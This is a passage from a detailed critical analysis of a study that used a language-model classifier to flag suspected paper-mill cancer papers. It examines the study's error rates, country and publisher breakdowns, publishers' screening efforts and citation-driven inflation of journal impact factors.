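Scancar and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, to the yearly counts of flagged papers from 1999 to 2022. The curve accounts for 92% of the variation in those counts (R-squared = 0.92).

These counts depend on the size of the cancer literature as well as on the flagged share, and both grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the model flagged 500 of 50,000 papers from 2000. If the count rose to 26,457 flagged papers by 2022, it would have grown 53-fold, doubling about every four years. The flagged share would have grown 15-fold and the literature 3.4-fold. Even if the share had stayed at 1%, the count would have more than tripled, and an exponential curve might have fitted that growth well too.

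An R-squared of 0.92 also doesn't show that an exponential curve fits better than other curves. An S-shaped curve looks almost exponential at first and then levels off, as the flagged count did after 2022. Growth had to slow at some point, whatever publishers and mills did. If the count kept doubling every four years, it would pass 171,656, the total number of cancer papers in the peak year, within about 11 years.

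Scancar and colleagues count the exponential rise in the flagged share as indirect support for the model, because paper mills expanded over the same period. The support is weak because China's research output and the number of microRNA studies also grew rapidly in those years.

### The early 1%

The first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s, so most of the flags on papers from the early 2000s are probably false.

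Even if all the flagged papers from the early 2000s are genuine, the model wrongly flagged only about 1% of genuine papers from that period. The false-positive rate of 4.4% from the internal test is therefore much too high for these papers, while the 0.9% from the external test fits well. With the error rates from the external test, the correction formula for imperfect tests gives a true share of mill papers of about 0.1% in the early 2000s and 16.8% in the early 2020s. With those from the internal test, it gives 13.4% for the early 2020s and an impossible negative share for the early 2000s.

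The limit of about 1% applies only to papers from that time. Hardly anyone studied microRNAs in 2000, so there were few genuine microRNA papers for the model to wrongly flag, but by 2020 there were thousands. The false-positive rate could have risen from 1% to 5% or more just because honest researchers took up the topics that mills also favour.

Scancar and colleagues also note that the model may miss older mill papers written in a different style, because its training examples come mainly from 2013 to 2023. If it does, mill papers were more common before 2010 than the flags suggest, and the true rise was smaller.

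### China's growing output

Chinese papers make up a growing part of the corpus, and the model flags them far more often than others. This growth alone would raise the overall flagged share, but it can't explain the whole change. Over the full period, the model flagged 3.9% of papers from outside China. If that percentage had been the same every year, the overall share could never have been as low as 1%.

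The flagged share outside China must therefore have risen, from about 1% at most to well above 3.9% in some later years. Growth in a few countries with high flagged shares doesn't account for this, because excluding Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia lowers the 3.9% only to 3.4%. Even the United States' share, 2% for the whole period, is above the early total. The share must also have risen within some countries.

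China still accounts for much of the later increase. If 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of other papers were flagged, the long-run averages, China would have to publish about 36% of all cancer papers for the overall flagged share to reach 15.4%. That is plausible for the early 2020s, given that China published 19% over the whole period and its output was growing. If China had published only 3%, the overall flagged share would have been about 5%.

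How much of the rise is real thus depends largely on whether the model flagged Chinese papers correctly. As an extreme case, suppose that there were no paper mills and that the model wrongly flagged 30% of Chinese papers every year. If China's share of the corpus grew from 3% to 36%, these errors alone would raise the overall flagged share from 0.9% to 10.8%, which is most of the observed rise.

This extreme case is unlikely because it would leave almost no flags for papers from other countries in the early 2000s, and it doesn't explain why the share later rose outside China. But a smaller bias could still exaggerate the increase. The flagged share of Chinese papers from 1999 to 2003 would help measure that bias.

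### The dates of the training papers

The mill papers from the Retraction Watch database peak in 2022, the same year as the flagged papers. Mills may have been most active then, or the model may be best at detecting papers from the years with the most training examples.

The control papers could add to this effect. Scancar and colleagues drew them from a corpus that goes back to 1999, and they don't report matching the controls to the mill papers by year. If the controls were older on average, the model may have learned to associate recent vocabulary with mills. The phrase "long non-coding RNA", for example, would be rare in older controls whether or not mills existed.

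This effect has a limited size, because American researchers use recent vocabulary too and the model flagged only 2% of their papers. New terms might matter more in combination with other features, such as a laboratory topic or the conventions of Chinese scientific English. To check, the researchers could retrain the model with controls from the same years as the mill papers and see whether the flagged share rises less steeply.

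In the tests, the model missed at least a fifth of the mill papers from 2014 and 2015, and about two fifths if half the test papers from those years were controls. These misses distort the middle of the curve. If mills had produced 10% of cancer papers in 2014, the model would have correctly flagged 6% to 8% of that year's papers, compared with 8.7% at its usual sensitivity. The true increase may therefore have started earlier and been less steep than the curve suggests.

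Some evidence of growth doesn't depend on the model. Sabina Alam, director of publishing ethics and integrity at Taylor & Francis, told GIJN that none of the 175 ethics cases that reached her team in 2019 concerned paper mills. In 2023, half of the team's almost 4,000 cases involved them. Part of this increase must come from publishers looking harder, since mills were already active in 2019. The cases also cover all fields and include manuscripts that were never published.

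### Late indexing as a cause of the fall

Scancar and colleagues suggest three reasons for the change after 2022: publishers and researchers may be acting against paper mills, the mills may have adopted new templates with the rise of AI, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

Late indexing is the easiest to assess. Some papers from 2024 were probably still missing when the researchers downloaded PubMed in March 2025, but PubMed had already had more than a year to add those from 2023.

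Papers missing from PubMed would lower the number of flagged papers, but they wouldn't lower the flagged share unless PubMed was slower to add flagged papers than others. According to QUT's release, the share also peaked in 2022. Late indexing is therefore unlikely to fully explain the decline, though it may have exaggerated the fall in the 2024 count.

### Publishers' screening

In 2022, STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers, launched the Integrity Hub, a shared system that checks submitted manuscripts for signs of paper mills. STM (2025) reported that more than 35 publishers were using the hub to screen 125,000 manuscripts a month and were intercepting about 1,000 of these for suspected mill activity.

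This comes to 12,000 manuscripts a year in all fields. Cancer papers make up about 15% of the original research articles in PubMed. If they made up the same share of the intercepted manuscripts, about 1,800 a year concerned cancer, and the model would have flagged about 1,600 of those if they had been published. That is about 0.9% of the cancer papers in the peak year, so screening on this scale could lower the flagged share by nearly one percentage point. Mills probably send a higher proportion of cancer manuscripts than this, which would make the effect larger.

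However, that estimate assumes that every intercepted manuscript would otherwise have been published and that none appeared elsewhere. Editors would have rejected some anyway, and mills can send the rest to other journals. The hub was also new in 2022 and may have handled far fewer manuscripts in 2023 than in 2025.

Publishers also screen submissions outside the hub. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, describes a large publisher that used its own new tool to check more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Some publishers now employ more than 100 people to work on research integrity. But the interviewees still considered false positives a problem, and STM gives no figure for how many of the intercepted manuscripts came from mills.

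The hub's coverage remains incomplete. It handles 125,000 manuscripts a month, or 1.5 million a year, while researchers published 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024. Only a limited proportion of the world's thousands of publishers take part, as Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) notes, so mills can submit to the others.

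According to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), a broker called the Academic Research and Development Association used its website to list journals in which it guaranteed publication. Scopus, a large database of research literature, dropped 33.3% of the listed journals, compared with 0.5% of other journals. The broker then added new ones to its list. If mills moved from journals in PubMed to journals outside it, the flagged share would fall even if they sold as many papers as before.

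Retractions probably did little to lower the flagged share directly, because retracted papers stayed in the corpus. Closing journals, such as the 19 that Wiley shut after buying Hindawi, could have lowered it more by leaving mills with fewer places to publish.

### AI-written text and new templates

The flagged share peaked in 2022 and then fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, so Future Campus was wrong to report that the rate of flagged papers had risen massively since language models became easily accessible. AI-written text is more likely to explain the fall than the rise, because it may make mill papers harder for the screening model to recognise.

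In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often each word appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2024 with the frequency they projected from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. By combining many such words, they estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The figure was around 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and around 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia.

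The wording therefore changed most in China, where most of the flagged papers come from. If mills and their customers had rewritten 20% of the Chinese papers that the model would otherwise have flagged, and the model had missed them all, the overall flagged share would have dropped by about two percentage points, which may be more than enough to explain a slight fall.

Honest authors also use language models to edit their papers. If the screening model had learned to associate Chinese scientific English with paper mills, AI editing could remove some features of that English and reduce false positives. The flagged share would then fall even if the number of mill papers stayed the same. AI editing could also increase false positives if it made honest abstracts more uniform and thus more like templates.

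Scancar and colleagues could measure these effects by having a language model rewrite a few hundred known mill abstracts and a few hundred genuine ones from before 2022. If the scores of the mill abstracts dropped sharply, AI-written text would be a likely reason for the fall in the flagged share.

AI explains the 2024 figures better than the 2023 figures. Journals can take months to review and publish a paper, so many papers published in early 2023 must have been written before ChatGPT existed.

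Mills may also have moved to different subjects. Spick and colleagues found a surge in papers using nine health datasets. The number of these papers tripled between 2022 and 2025, rising 4.2-fold for China and 1.9-fold for the rest of the world. Over the same period, the number of papers using the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, a collection of data on cancer cells, fell by about 40%, and the number using data from the International Cancer Genome Consortium fell by half.

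These trends would fit mills moving from cancer biology to health surveys and drug-safety records. In that case, mills would be producing fewer cancer papers, whereas AI rewriting would only hide them. But Spick and colleagues didn't trace individual customers or mills, and interest in a cancer dataset can also decline because better data have become available. The timing also fits only partly, since papers based on three of the nine datasets began to exceed the earlier trend in 2023, but the rise for others came in 2024 or 2025.

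### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The explanations lead to different predictions for later papers:

| Explanation | Flagged share in 2025 and 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better screening by publishers | Falls most at publishers that screen heavily | Copied images and faulty reagents also become rarer there |
| AI-written text or new templates | Falls with the present model, but rises again after retraining on recent mill papers | Copied images and faulty reagents remain common |
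| A move to other subjects | Falls in laboratory cancer research | Formulaic papers increase in other fields |
| Late indexing | Little change, but the counts for 2023 and especially 2024 rise in a newer copy of PubMed | No change |

The published screen ends in 2024, so it can't test these predictions. Running the existing model on a newer copy of PubMed would settle the question of late indexing and add figures for 2025. Investigators would have to check images and reagents in a sample of recent papers to tell the other explanations apart.

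The newer screening figures are ambiguous. STM (2026) reported in June that more than 50 publishers were using the hub to screen 200,000 manuscripts a month, but the number intercepted was still about 1,000. If both figures are current, the interception rate fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Mills may have been submitting less or avoiding detection better, or the new publishers may have received fewer mill manuscripts. The figure of 1,000 may also be old, because the June document still gives September 2025 as the date of its data.

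Formulaic papers have kept increasing outside laboratory cancer research. In Spick and colleagues' data, publication of papers using TriNetX, a network of patient records, and CDC WONDER, a US public health database, accelerated most in 2025. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of the titles of CDC WONDER papers in 2022 and 69% in 2025. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) note that similar manuscripts based on the health survey NHANES have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. An interviewee in STM's report described a comparable surge in papers using public datasets, which led one publisher to reject papers without peer review if they didn't meet a new standard.

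Fabricated references are another warning sign. Price (2026), in *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*, describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, and fabricated citations had increased 12-fold in two years. Language models often invent references, so careless use by individual researchers could explain much of the increase. The audit covers all of biomedicine and doesn't identify mill papers, but it gives little reason to think unreliable papers became rarer after 2022.

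## Publishers with the highest shares and the highest counts

Fairly small publishers have the highest flagged shares, while the three largest have the most flagged papers. Scancar and colleagues charted the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers and gave figures in the text for nine. These six have the highest shares:

| Publisher | Flagged papers | All cancer papers | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
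| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 4,199 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 2,776 | 45% |
| E-Century Publishing | 4,620 | 10,510 | 44% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 49,796 | 38% |
| Ivyspring International Publisher | 3,065 | 10,069 | 30% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 10,302 | 30% |

Verduci's figures come from a single journal, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, as do International Scientific Literature's, from *Medical Science Monitor*. The six publishers account for 13% of all flagged papers but only 3% of the corpus. More than half of their flagged papers appeared in Spandidos journals.

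The ranking by count looks quite different:

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Part of all flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 40,293 | 15.4% |
| Elsevier | 39,753 | 15.2% |
| Wiley | 28,330 | 10.8% |
| All three | 108,376 | 41.5% |

Around 10% of each of the three publishers' cancer papers were flagged, close to the average for the corpus. Together they account for 41% of the flagged papers, mainly because they publish about that proportion of all cancer papers. Future Campus reports that around 8% of their papers were flagged, a figure that probably comes from the preprint. The counts hardly differ between the preprint and the BMJ version, so the researchers may have changed how they assigned papers to publishers, or "around 10%" may be loosely rounded.

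The chart leaves out publishers with few flagged papers. A publisher with 300 cancer papers wouldn't appear even if the model had flagged them all, so another publisher may have a higher share than Verduci.

### Journals within the large publishers

The flagged papers of the three largest publishers are spread over more than 500 journals, and a publisher's average share can hide large differences between its journals. For example, if Springer Nature had owned the *European Review*, the journal's 2,834 flagged papers would have raised the company's share by only about 0.6 percentage points.

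A large publisher's retractions can be concentrated in one journal. In their 2022 study of retracted mill papers, Candal-Pedreira and colleagues counted 93 from Elsevier, 50 of them in *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy*. The journal retracted 136 papers in 2026, after Elsevier's research integrity team reviewed its contents and found problems with images, changes of authorship and citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026).

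### Countries, topics and training papers

A publisher's flagged share depends on its authors' countries and fields as well as on how well its editors check manuscripts. Scancar and colleagues published no comparison adjusted for country, topic or year, so readers can't tell from the ranking which publishers have the weakest checks.

Country mix could explain some of the high shares. The model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of others, so Ivyspring and IOS Press would reach 30% if a little over 80% of their cancer papers were Chinese. The other four publishers have shares above 36%, which is more than country mix alone would produce even if all their papers were Chinese. Spandidos is only slightly above 36%, and a preference for laboratory studies of genes could explain the difference.

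The *European Review*'s flags are much harder to explain as false positives. The model flagged its cancer papers about as often as the papers that Oste and colleagues had identified as problematic because of their cell lines. Even at the highest false-positive rate possible for Chinese papers as a whole, about 36%, some 62% of the journal's cancer papers would have to come from paper mills for the model to flag 67% of them. The false-positive rate could be higher for one journal with an unusual mix of topics, but nobody has measured it. For the three largest publishers, by contrast, a false-positive rate of 10% would account for every flag.

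The model could also have learned the journal's house style. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found 166 retracted mill papers in the *European Review*, more than in any other journal, and the model was probably trained on some of them. Scancar and colleagues removed journal-specific formatting from the abstracts, but phrases that copy-editors prefer would remain. If house style caused the flags, the model should flag the journal's Italian and American papers about as often as its Chinese ones.

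Spandidos papers will resemble the training papers to some extent because Spandidos was the second most common publisher among the retracted papers used to train the model. It was also the third most common in the image experts' lists. Gene-sequence errors are better evidence because they don't depend on wording, and Park and colleagues confirmed them in 12% of the papers they screened from *Oncology Reports*, a Spandidos journal.

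Wiley's flagged share is average even though Wiley, through Hindawi, was the most common publisher among the retracted training papers. The most likely reason is that Wiley has so many other papers in the corpus. At a flagged share of 10%, its total would be about 280,000, and most of these papers presumably have little in common with the retracted Hindawi papers. A separate figure for Hindawi would be more informative, but the article doesn't give one.

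### Hindawi's retractions

Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers from Hindawi over two years. *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research*, published in The Conversation, later gave a count of more than 11,300. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation index, removed 19 Hindawi journals from it. Wiley closed 19 as well, though not necessarily the same ones. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who has raised concerns about hundreds of papers, told Times Higher Education that he recognised many of the removed journals as full of paper-mill work. Wiley had already lost $9 million by pausing Hindawi's special issues for three months.

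These retractions support the view that mills had published on a large scale through one of the three biggest publishers, but they account for few of Wiley's flagged papers. The corpus contained only 2,270 retracted papers tagged "Paper Mill" across all publishers. Even if all of them had come from Hindawi and the model had flagged every one, they would make up 8% of Wiley's 28,330 flagged papers. The other 26,000 or so are undetected mill papers, papers retracted for other reasons, or false positives, and the publisher figures don't separate these groups.

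Wiley now uses a detection tool that flags up to one in seven submissions, according to The Conversation. That rate isn't comparable with Wiley's 10% share in the cancer screen, because the tool checks manuscripts in all fields before publication and uses different signals.

### Why retractions are a poor measure of publishers

Ranking publishers by retractions would give a different order. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found the most retracted mill papers at Wiley (205), followed by Verduci (166), Sage (153) and Spandidos (152). Elsevier had 93, although the model flagged 14 times as many cancer papers from Elsevier as from Verduci.

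Such counts depend heavily on a few mass retractions. Of the 204 retractions that Byrne and colleagues linked to mills or similar services, 151 (74%) were part of mass retractions, and a third were from a single journal, *RSC Advances*. A publisher that thoroughly investigates one journal can therefore look worse than a publisher that doesn't investigate at all.

In a February 2026 preprint, Jonas Oppenlaender of the University of Oulu found that Elsevier had the lowest retraction rate of the nine publishers with the most retractions, and that it reinstated retracted papers most often. Retraction rates varied about a hundredfold between publishers. Oppenlaender told Retraction Watch that this reflected "different editorial cultures and detection strategies, not just different levels of misconduct".

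Elsevier's average share in the screen could be too low, because a publisher that rarely retracts papers gives the model few examples to learn from.

### *Bioengineered*

The clean-up of the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* has taken years. In 2021, its editors noticed a sudden rise in submissions and in requests to change the authors after submission. The journal retracted 86 papers between January 2022 and May 2025. In a March 2025 preprint, René Aquarius of Radboud University and other investigators reported hundreds of papers with questionable images that carried no warning. According to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025), they concluded that the publisher's measures seemed to have stopped most new mill submissions but had left a backlog of old papers.

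Clarivate removed the journal from Web of Science in its April 2025 update, after keeping it on hold for about a year. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was "disappointed" because it had taken action against the mill. In July 2025 the publisher stopped accepting submissions to the journal to concentrate on the investigations, and it put notices on more than 1,000 articles. The 119 retractions of October 2026 came five years after the first warning signs.

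A high flagged share could also come from older papers at a journal whose current checks are good. The publisher figures combine all years from 1999 to 2024, so they can't distinguish such a journal from one that still accepts many mill papers. Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis, was the third most common publisher among the retracted training papers, so the model should detect at least some of the mill papers in Informa's journals.

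### Removals from indexes and China's official lists

Decisions by journal indexes are another outside check on the rankings. Clarivate judges journals against 24 quality criteria and puts a journal on hold when it has valid concerns. About 85% of journals put on hold are eventually removed from the index, according to a Clarivate blog post quoted by Retraction Watch. A removed journal also loses its impact factor, which makes it less attractive to both honest authors and paper-mill customers.

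Several recent cases involve the largest publishers:

- Springer Nature's *Cureus* left Web of Science on 27 October 2025, as Cureus (2025) announced.
- Clarivate removed Elsevier's *Science of the Total Environment* the following month. The journal has since retracted 165 papers, most of them for suspicious changes in authorship or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026).
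- Elsevier's *Heliyon* kept its place after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions, as Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* reports.
- PubMed put Springer Nature's *Scientific Reports* on hold in October 2026 while the US National Library of Medicine re-evaluates it, according to Retraction Watch. If the library drops the journal, later screens based on PubMed may not include its new papers.

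These cases confirm that a publisher with an average flagged share can still have journals with problems. They are weak evidence about paper mills in cancer research, because the indexes consider many kinds of problem and most of these journals cover much more than cancer.

The Chinese government has also listed some of the publishers with high shares as "in conflict with academic rigour". Scancar and colleagues treat this as support for their results, but they don't name the publishers or say how many there are. The official lists may not be independent of the screen, since officials may have relied on some of the same retractions as the training set. A listing could also lower a publisher's flagged share by leading Chinese authors to submit elsewhere, even if the editors changed nothing.

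### *Oncotarget* and the missed papers

The model may also understate some publishers' shares. Rapamycin Press, which publishes *Oncotarget* under the name Impact Journals, accounted for 7% of the mill papers that the model missed in the two tests, but 3% of all test papers.

As with the figures for China, this comparison includes the controls, so it exaggerates the difference. The tests contained about 200 papers from Rapamycin Press, and the model missed about 30. If all 200 were mill papers, it missed 15% of them, only slightly more than the 13% for mill papers in general. If some were controls, the miss rate would be higher. Wiley's slightly higher share of the missed papers, 14% compared with 12%, is just as hard to interpret.

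Impact Journals' *Oncotarget editorial highlights advances in scientific integrity and publishing transparency* (2026) describes an April editorial by *Oncotarget*'s Scientific Integrity Office. The office used Argos, a commercial tool that rates the risk of published articles, and found a spike in the journal's "high risk" articles from 2015 to 2017. It compared the journal with *Cancer Letters* and *Oncology Reports* and blamed the lack of good image-checking tools at the time.

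A lack of tools can explain why editors missed manipulated images, but not why the problem grew so suddenly in 2015, since the journal had no such tools before then either. The office also says that larger journals typically have a smaller percentage of high-risk articles. *Oncotarget* published an average of 2,240 articles a year from 2014 to 2025, more than four times as many as *Oncology Reports*. But a percentage already adjusts for a journal's size, so the link between size and percentage still needs explaining.

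The journal is an interested party. The Scientist's *retraction watch*, a page of news stories, lists the journal's removal from Medline, the US National Library of Medicine's selective index of journals, next to items from 2017. The 2026 editorial calls for indexes to use independent tools when they evaluate journals and to discuss openly how they remove them. Still, the journal's admission of a spike is more credible than a denial would be, because it goes against the journal's interests.

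The model missed an unusually high proportion of mill papers from 2014 and 2015, and the spike at *Oncotarget* began in 2015. One mill with a style that the training set lacks could have produced some of the missed papers and some of those in the spike. But the model missed more than 100 mill papers from those two years, and at most about 30 of all the papers it missed came from Rapamycin Press, so most of the missed papers from 2014 and 2015 must have come from other publishers.

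### Responses from the publishers

None of the nine publishers in the two tables is known to have replied publicly to the January study. *Oncotarget*'s April announcement doesn't mention it. The closest thing to a response is the pilot at three journals of a major publisher that Scancar and colleagues don't name.

In July 2024, before the study appeared, Verduci reported that it had added checks to peer review at the *European Review*, subscribed to software that detects manipulated images and plagiarism, and begun a campaign of retractions. By then, an investigation of one special issue had led to five retractions and three corrections. In November 2024 the publisher told authors that the journal's indexing status had changed, but did not name the index.

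The journal then replaced its editor-in-chief and went from two issues a month to one. Verduci Editore's *Announcing changes in the Editorial Board and Publishing Schedule* (2024) presents the new schedule as a way to give each issue more attention. Both changes took effect in January 2025, just after the period the screen covers, so the 67% doesn't measure their effect.

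## High-impact journals and the citations of flagged papers

Flagged papers are also common in high-impact journals, making up 11.7% of papers published in 2022 in the top 10% of cancer journals by impact factor. A second study by Adrian Barnett's group looked at 20 molecular oncology journals and found that flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than other papers in the first years after publication. If paper mills arranged some of these citations, they also raised the journals' impact factors.

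A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year:

impact factor for 2022 = citations in 2022 to articles from 2020 and 2021 / number of articles from 2020 and 2021

For example, a journal whose 200 articles from 2020 and 2021 received 1,400 citations in 2022 has an impact factor of 7.

### The top 10% of journals

Scancar and colleagues used impact factors from the ranking service SCImago to calculate the share of papers flagged in the top 10% of journals each year. This share was low in the early 2000s but reached 3,383 of 28,991 papers in 2022. They conclude that paper mills "have grown in ambition and now target higher impact factor journals".

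The top journals still had a lower share of flagged papers than the rest. If 2022 was the peak year, with 26,457 of 171,656 papers flagged, the share in all other journals was 16.2%. The real difference may be smaller, because about a third of the control papers came from four prestigious journals. The model may have learned to associate the style of such journals with genuine work, and may miss some mill papers there.

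The rise over time is harder to interpret because the top 10% is a different set of journals each year. The impact factor needed to enter the group rose from 3 in 1999 to 7 in 2021, so a journal that stayed at 4 would have dropped out.

The flagged share among the top 10% of journals can rise when new journals enter the group, even if no journal's own share changes. Suppose the top journals publish 20,000 papers a year, of which the model flags 5%. If a journal with 2,000 papers, 5% of them flagged, is replaced by one with 2,000 papers, 40% of them flagged, the group's share rises to 8.5%. The researchers could separate this effect from a real spread of mill papers by calculating the yearly share for only those journals that stayed in the top 10% throughout.

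Growth in Chinese research could also explain much of the rise. Over the long run, 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of others were flagged. At those rates, 11.7% of papers in the top journals would be flagged if about 24% of the journals' papers came from China.

### Flagged papers in 20 molecular oncology journals

Barnett and colleagues posted their second study on the preprint server bioRxiv in May 2026. The journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and QUT announced the results in October in *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026).

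The researchers ran the model on 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 molecular oncology journals with high impact factors. It flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%), including at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. That journal started only in 2020, and its papers probably resemble the controls from *Cancer Cell*, so its count of zero is less surprising.

Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), a news agency report on the journal version, says the flagged papers clustered in a few journals, including *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*. Pathmendra and colleagues had already found papers with faulty gene sequences in *Molecular Cancer*, so suspicion of that journal doesn't depend on the model alone.

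Flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than other papers within one to three years of publication, after which the gap narrowed. The figure in Nature's newsletter *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, "double the citations", is the top of that range. The title also overstates the evidence, because the model selected the papers for their wording and some of them are probably genuine.

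Flagged papers also mostly cited other flagged papers and were mostly cited by them. Barnett and colleagues think that mills cite their own earlier products. Barnett said that a dishonest researcher who buys a paper also gets many citations with it. This fits Byrne and colleagues' account of mills that sell citations as an extra service, but the citation counts don't show whether anyone paid for the citations.

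*Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Pirelli collected offers for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from over 200 social media channels and matched them to 2,062 published papers in 366 conference proceedings of the engineering organisation IEEE. Those papers had unusual combinations of authors and showed signs of citation manipulation. Because they were identified from advertisements rather than writing style, a bias towards certain phrases can't explain the result. However, the study covers engineering conferences and doesn't show how common the practice is in cancer journals.

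Some citations to suspected mill papers must come from people unconnected to a mill. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. Guideline writers presumably cite them because they take the findings seriously.

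### How early citations raise an impact factor

Early citations matter to a journal because the impact factor excludes citations made after the second year following publication. The two hypothetical papers below each receive 30 citations in total, but paper B receives them sooner.

| Citations received | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 1 | 1 |
| First year after | 4 | 9 |
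| Second year after | 5 | 9 |
| Third to sixth year after | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |
| Counted towards the impact factor | 9 | 18 |

Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, all like paper A. Each year, the previous year's papers receive 400 citations and those from the year before that receive 500. The impact factor is 900 divided by 200, or 4.5. If 20 of the 100 papers each year are like paper B instead, the citations rise to 1,080 and the impact factor rises 20% to 5.4, even though no paper receives more citations over its lifetime.

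Barnett and colleagues created the two-year citation rate to estimate this effect at real journals. The news report by 许 gives the measure's purpose but not its formula. The name suggests the average number of citations per paper over two years, which is close to what an impact factor measures. The researchers estimated that flagged papers may have raised the rate of the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year, which would lift a rate of 10 to between 11 and 12.1. The increases don't compound, because each year's rate uses a different set of papers.

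An increase of this size could move a journal into the top 10%. If its impact factor were inflated by 21%, a journal would need an underlying impact factor of only 5.8 to reach the 2021 threshold of 7. At 10%, it would need 6.4. Some of the flagged papers in the January study's top group may therefore be there because citations to such papers lifted their journals into it. That would still be a serious problem, but a different one from mills getting papers into journals that were already prestigious.

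A higher impact factor also makes the next paper in the same journal worth more to a buyer, so mills have a reason to keep using a journal where they have already placed papers, and to cite those papers. The journal benefits too, even if its editors know nothing about the practice.

### What the 57% measures

Flagged papers account for 57% of the citations of *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*, according to 许. The Chinese wording could mean either that 57% of the citations the journals received were to their own flagged papers, or that 57% came from flagged papers published elsewhere.

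The first interpretation is more likely because, according to the sentence before the ambiguous one, flagged papers account for more than half of the citations some journals receive, which most naturally refers to the papers being cited. The second interpretation would also be surprising if the researchers counted citations from all sources, because the model flagged only about 15% of cancer papers even in the peak year, and many citations come from reviews, which the model was not built to classify. Flagged papers could more easily make up 57% of the citing papers if the researchers counted only citations among the 33,159 papers in their own set.

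The estimated inflation also supports the first interpretation, because it is much smaller than it would be if flagged papers had made 57% of all citations to a journal. In that case, removing those citations would cut the journal's citation rate by more than half.

The first interpretation also makes it possible to estimate how many of a journal's papers were flagged. Let *s* be the flagged share of its papers, and let *r* be the average number of citations to a flagged paper divided by the average for an unflagged one. If the inflation compares the journal's actual rate with the rate for its unflagged papers alone, then:

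inflation = *s* × (*r* − 1)

share of citations that go to flagged papers = *s* × *r* / (1 + inflation)

For the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*, the second value is 57%. An inflation of 10% then gives a flagged share of 53% and 19% more citations per flagged paper, while an inflation of 21% gives 48% and 44%. Either way, about half of the journal's papers would be flagged. This estimate is rough because the 57% and the yearly inflation figures may cover different periods.

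On these figures, the citation advantage of flagged papers within the journal is smaller than the 50% to 100% for all 20 journals together. Differences between journals could explain this. For example, one journal might publish 1,000 papers that each receive 20 citations, with half of them flagged, while another publishes 1,000 papers that each receive 10 citations, with 5% flagged. Flagged papers would have no advantage at either journal, but in the combined data they would average 19.1 citations and the others 13.4, a gap of 42%.

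The same thing would happen in the real data if flagged papers clustered in the most cited of the 20 journals and the researchers did not adjust for this. But such clustering can't explain the whole result, because flagged papers can raise the average at a single journal only if they receive more citations than its other papers.

### The replies from Day and BMC

Adam Day of Clear Skies questioned this study because of the model's false positives, and Barnett replied that the overall trend would hold in such a large sample. At the error rates from the January study's two tests, between 6% and 32% of the flagged papers would be genuine. Barnett's reply is convincing if these papers have ordinary citation counts, since they would make the citation gap between flagged and unflagged papers look smaller than it is. With 32% of such papers in the flagged group, an observed gap of 50% would mean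 that the mill papers received about 74% more citations than unflagged papers.

The reply fails if the genuine papers that the model mistakenly flags are unusually popular. If mill papers had no citation advantage and 32% of the flagged papers were genuine, those genuine papers would need 2.6 times as many citations as unflagged papers to produce a 50% gap, and 4.1 times as many to produce a 100% gap. Those are high averages for some 1,300 papers. But if 60% of the flagged papers were genuine, they would need only 1.8 times as many citations to produce the 50% gap.

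*Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research* belong to BioMed Central (BMC), part of Springer Nature. Selene Carey, BMC's publishing director, told reporters in July that staff were reviewing the findings and that BMC would act where appropriate. She declined to comment on whether suspicious papers had inflated the journals' impact factors while the review was under way.

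René Aquarius, who investigated *Bioengineered*, was more enthusiastic. People who monitor research integrity had long suspected mills of inflating citations, Aquarius said, and welcomed a clever confirmation. "Confirmation" is a little strong, because honest researchers could produce several of the same patterns.

### Fashionable topics as an innocent explanation

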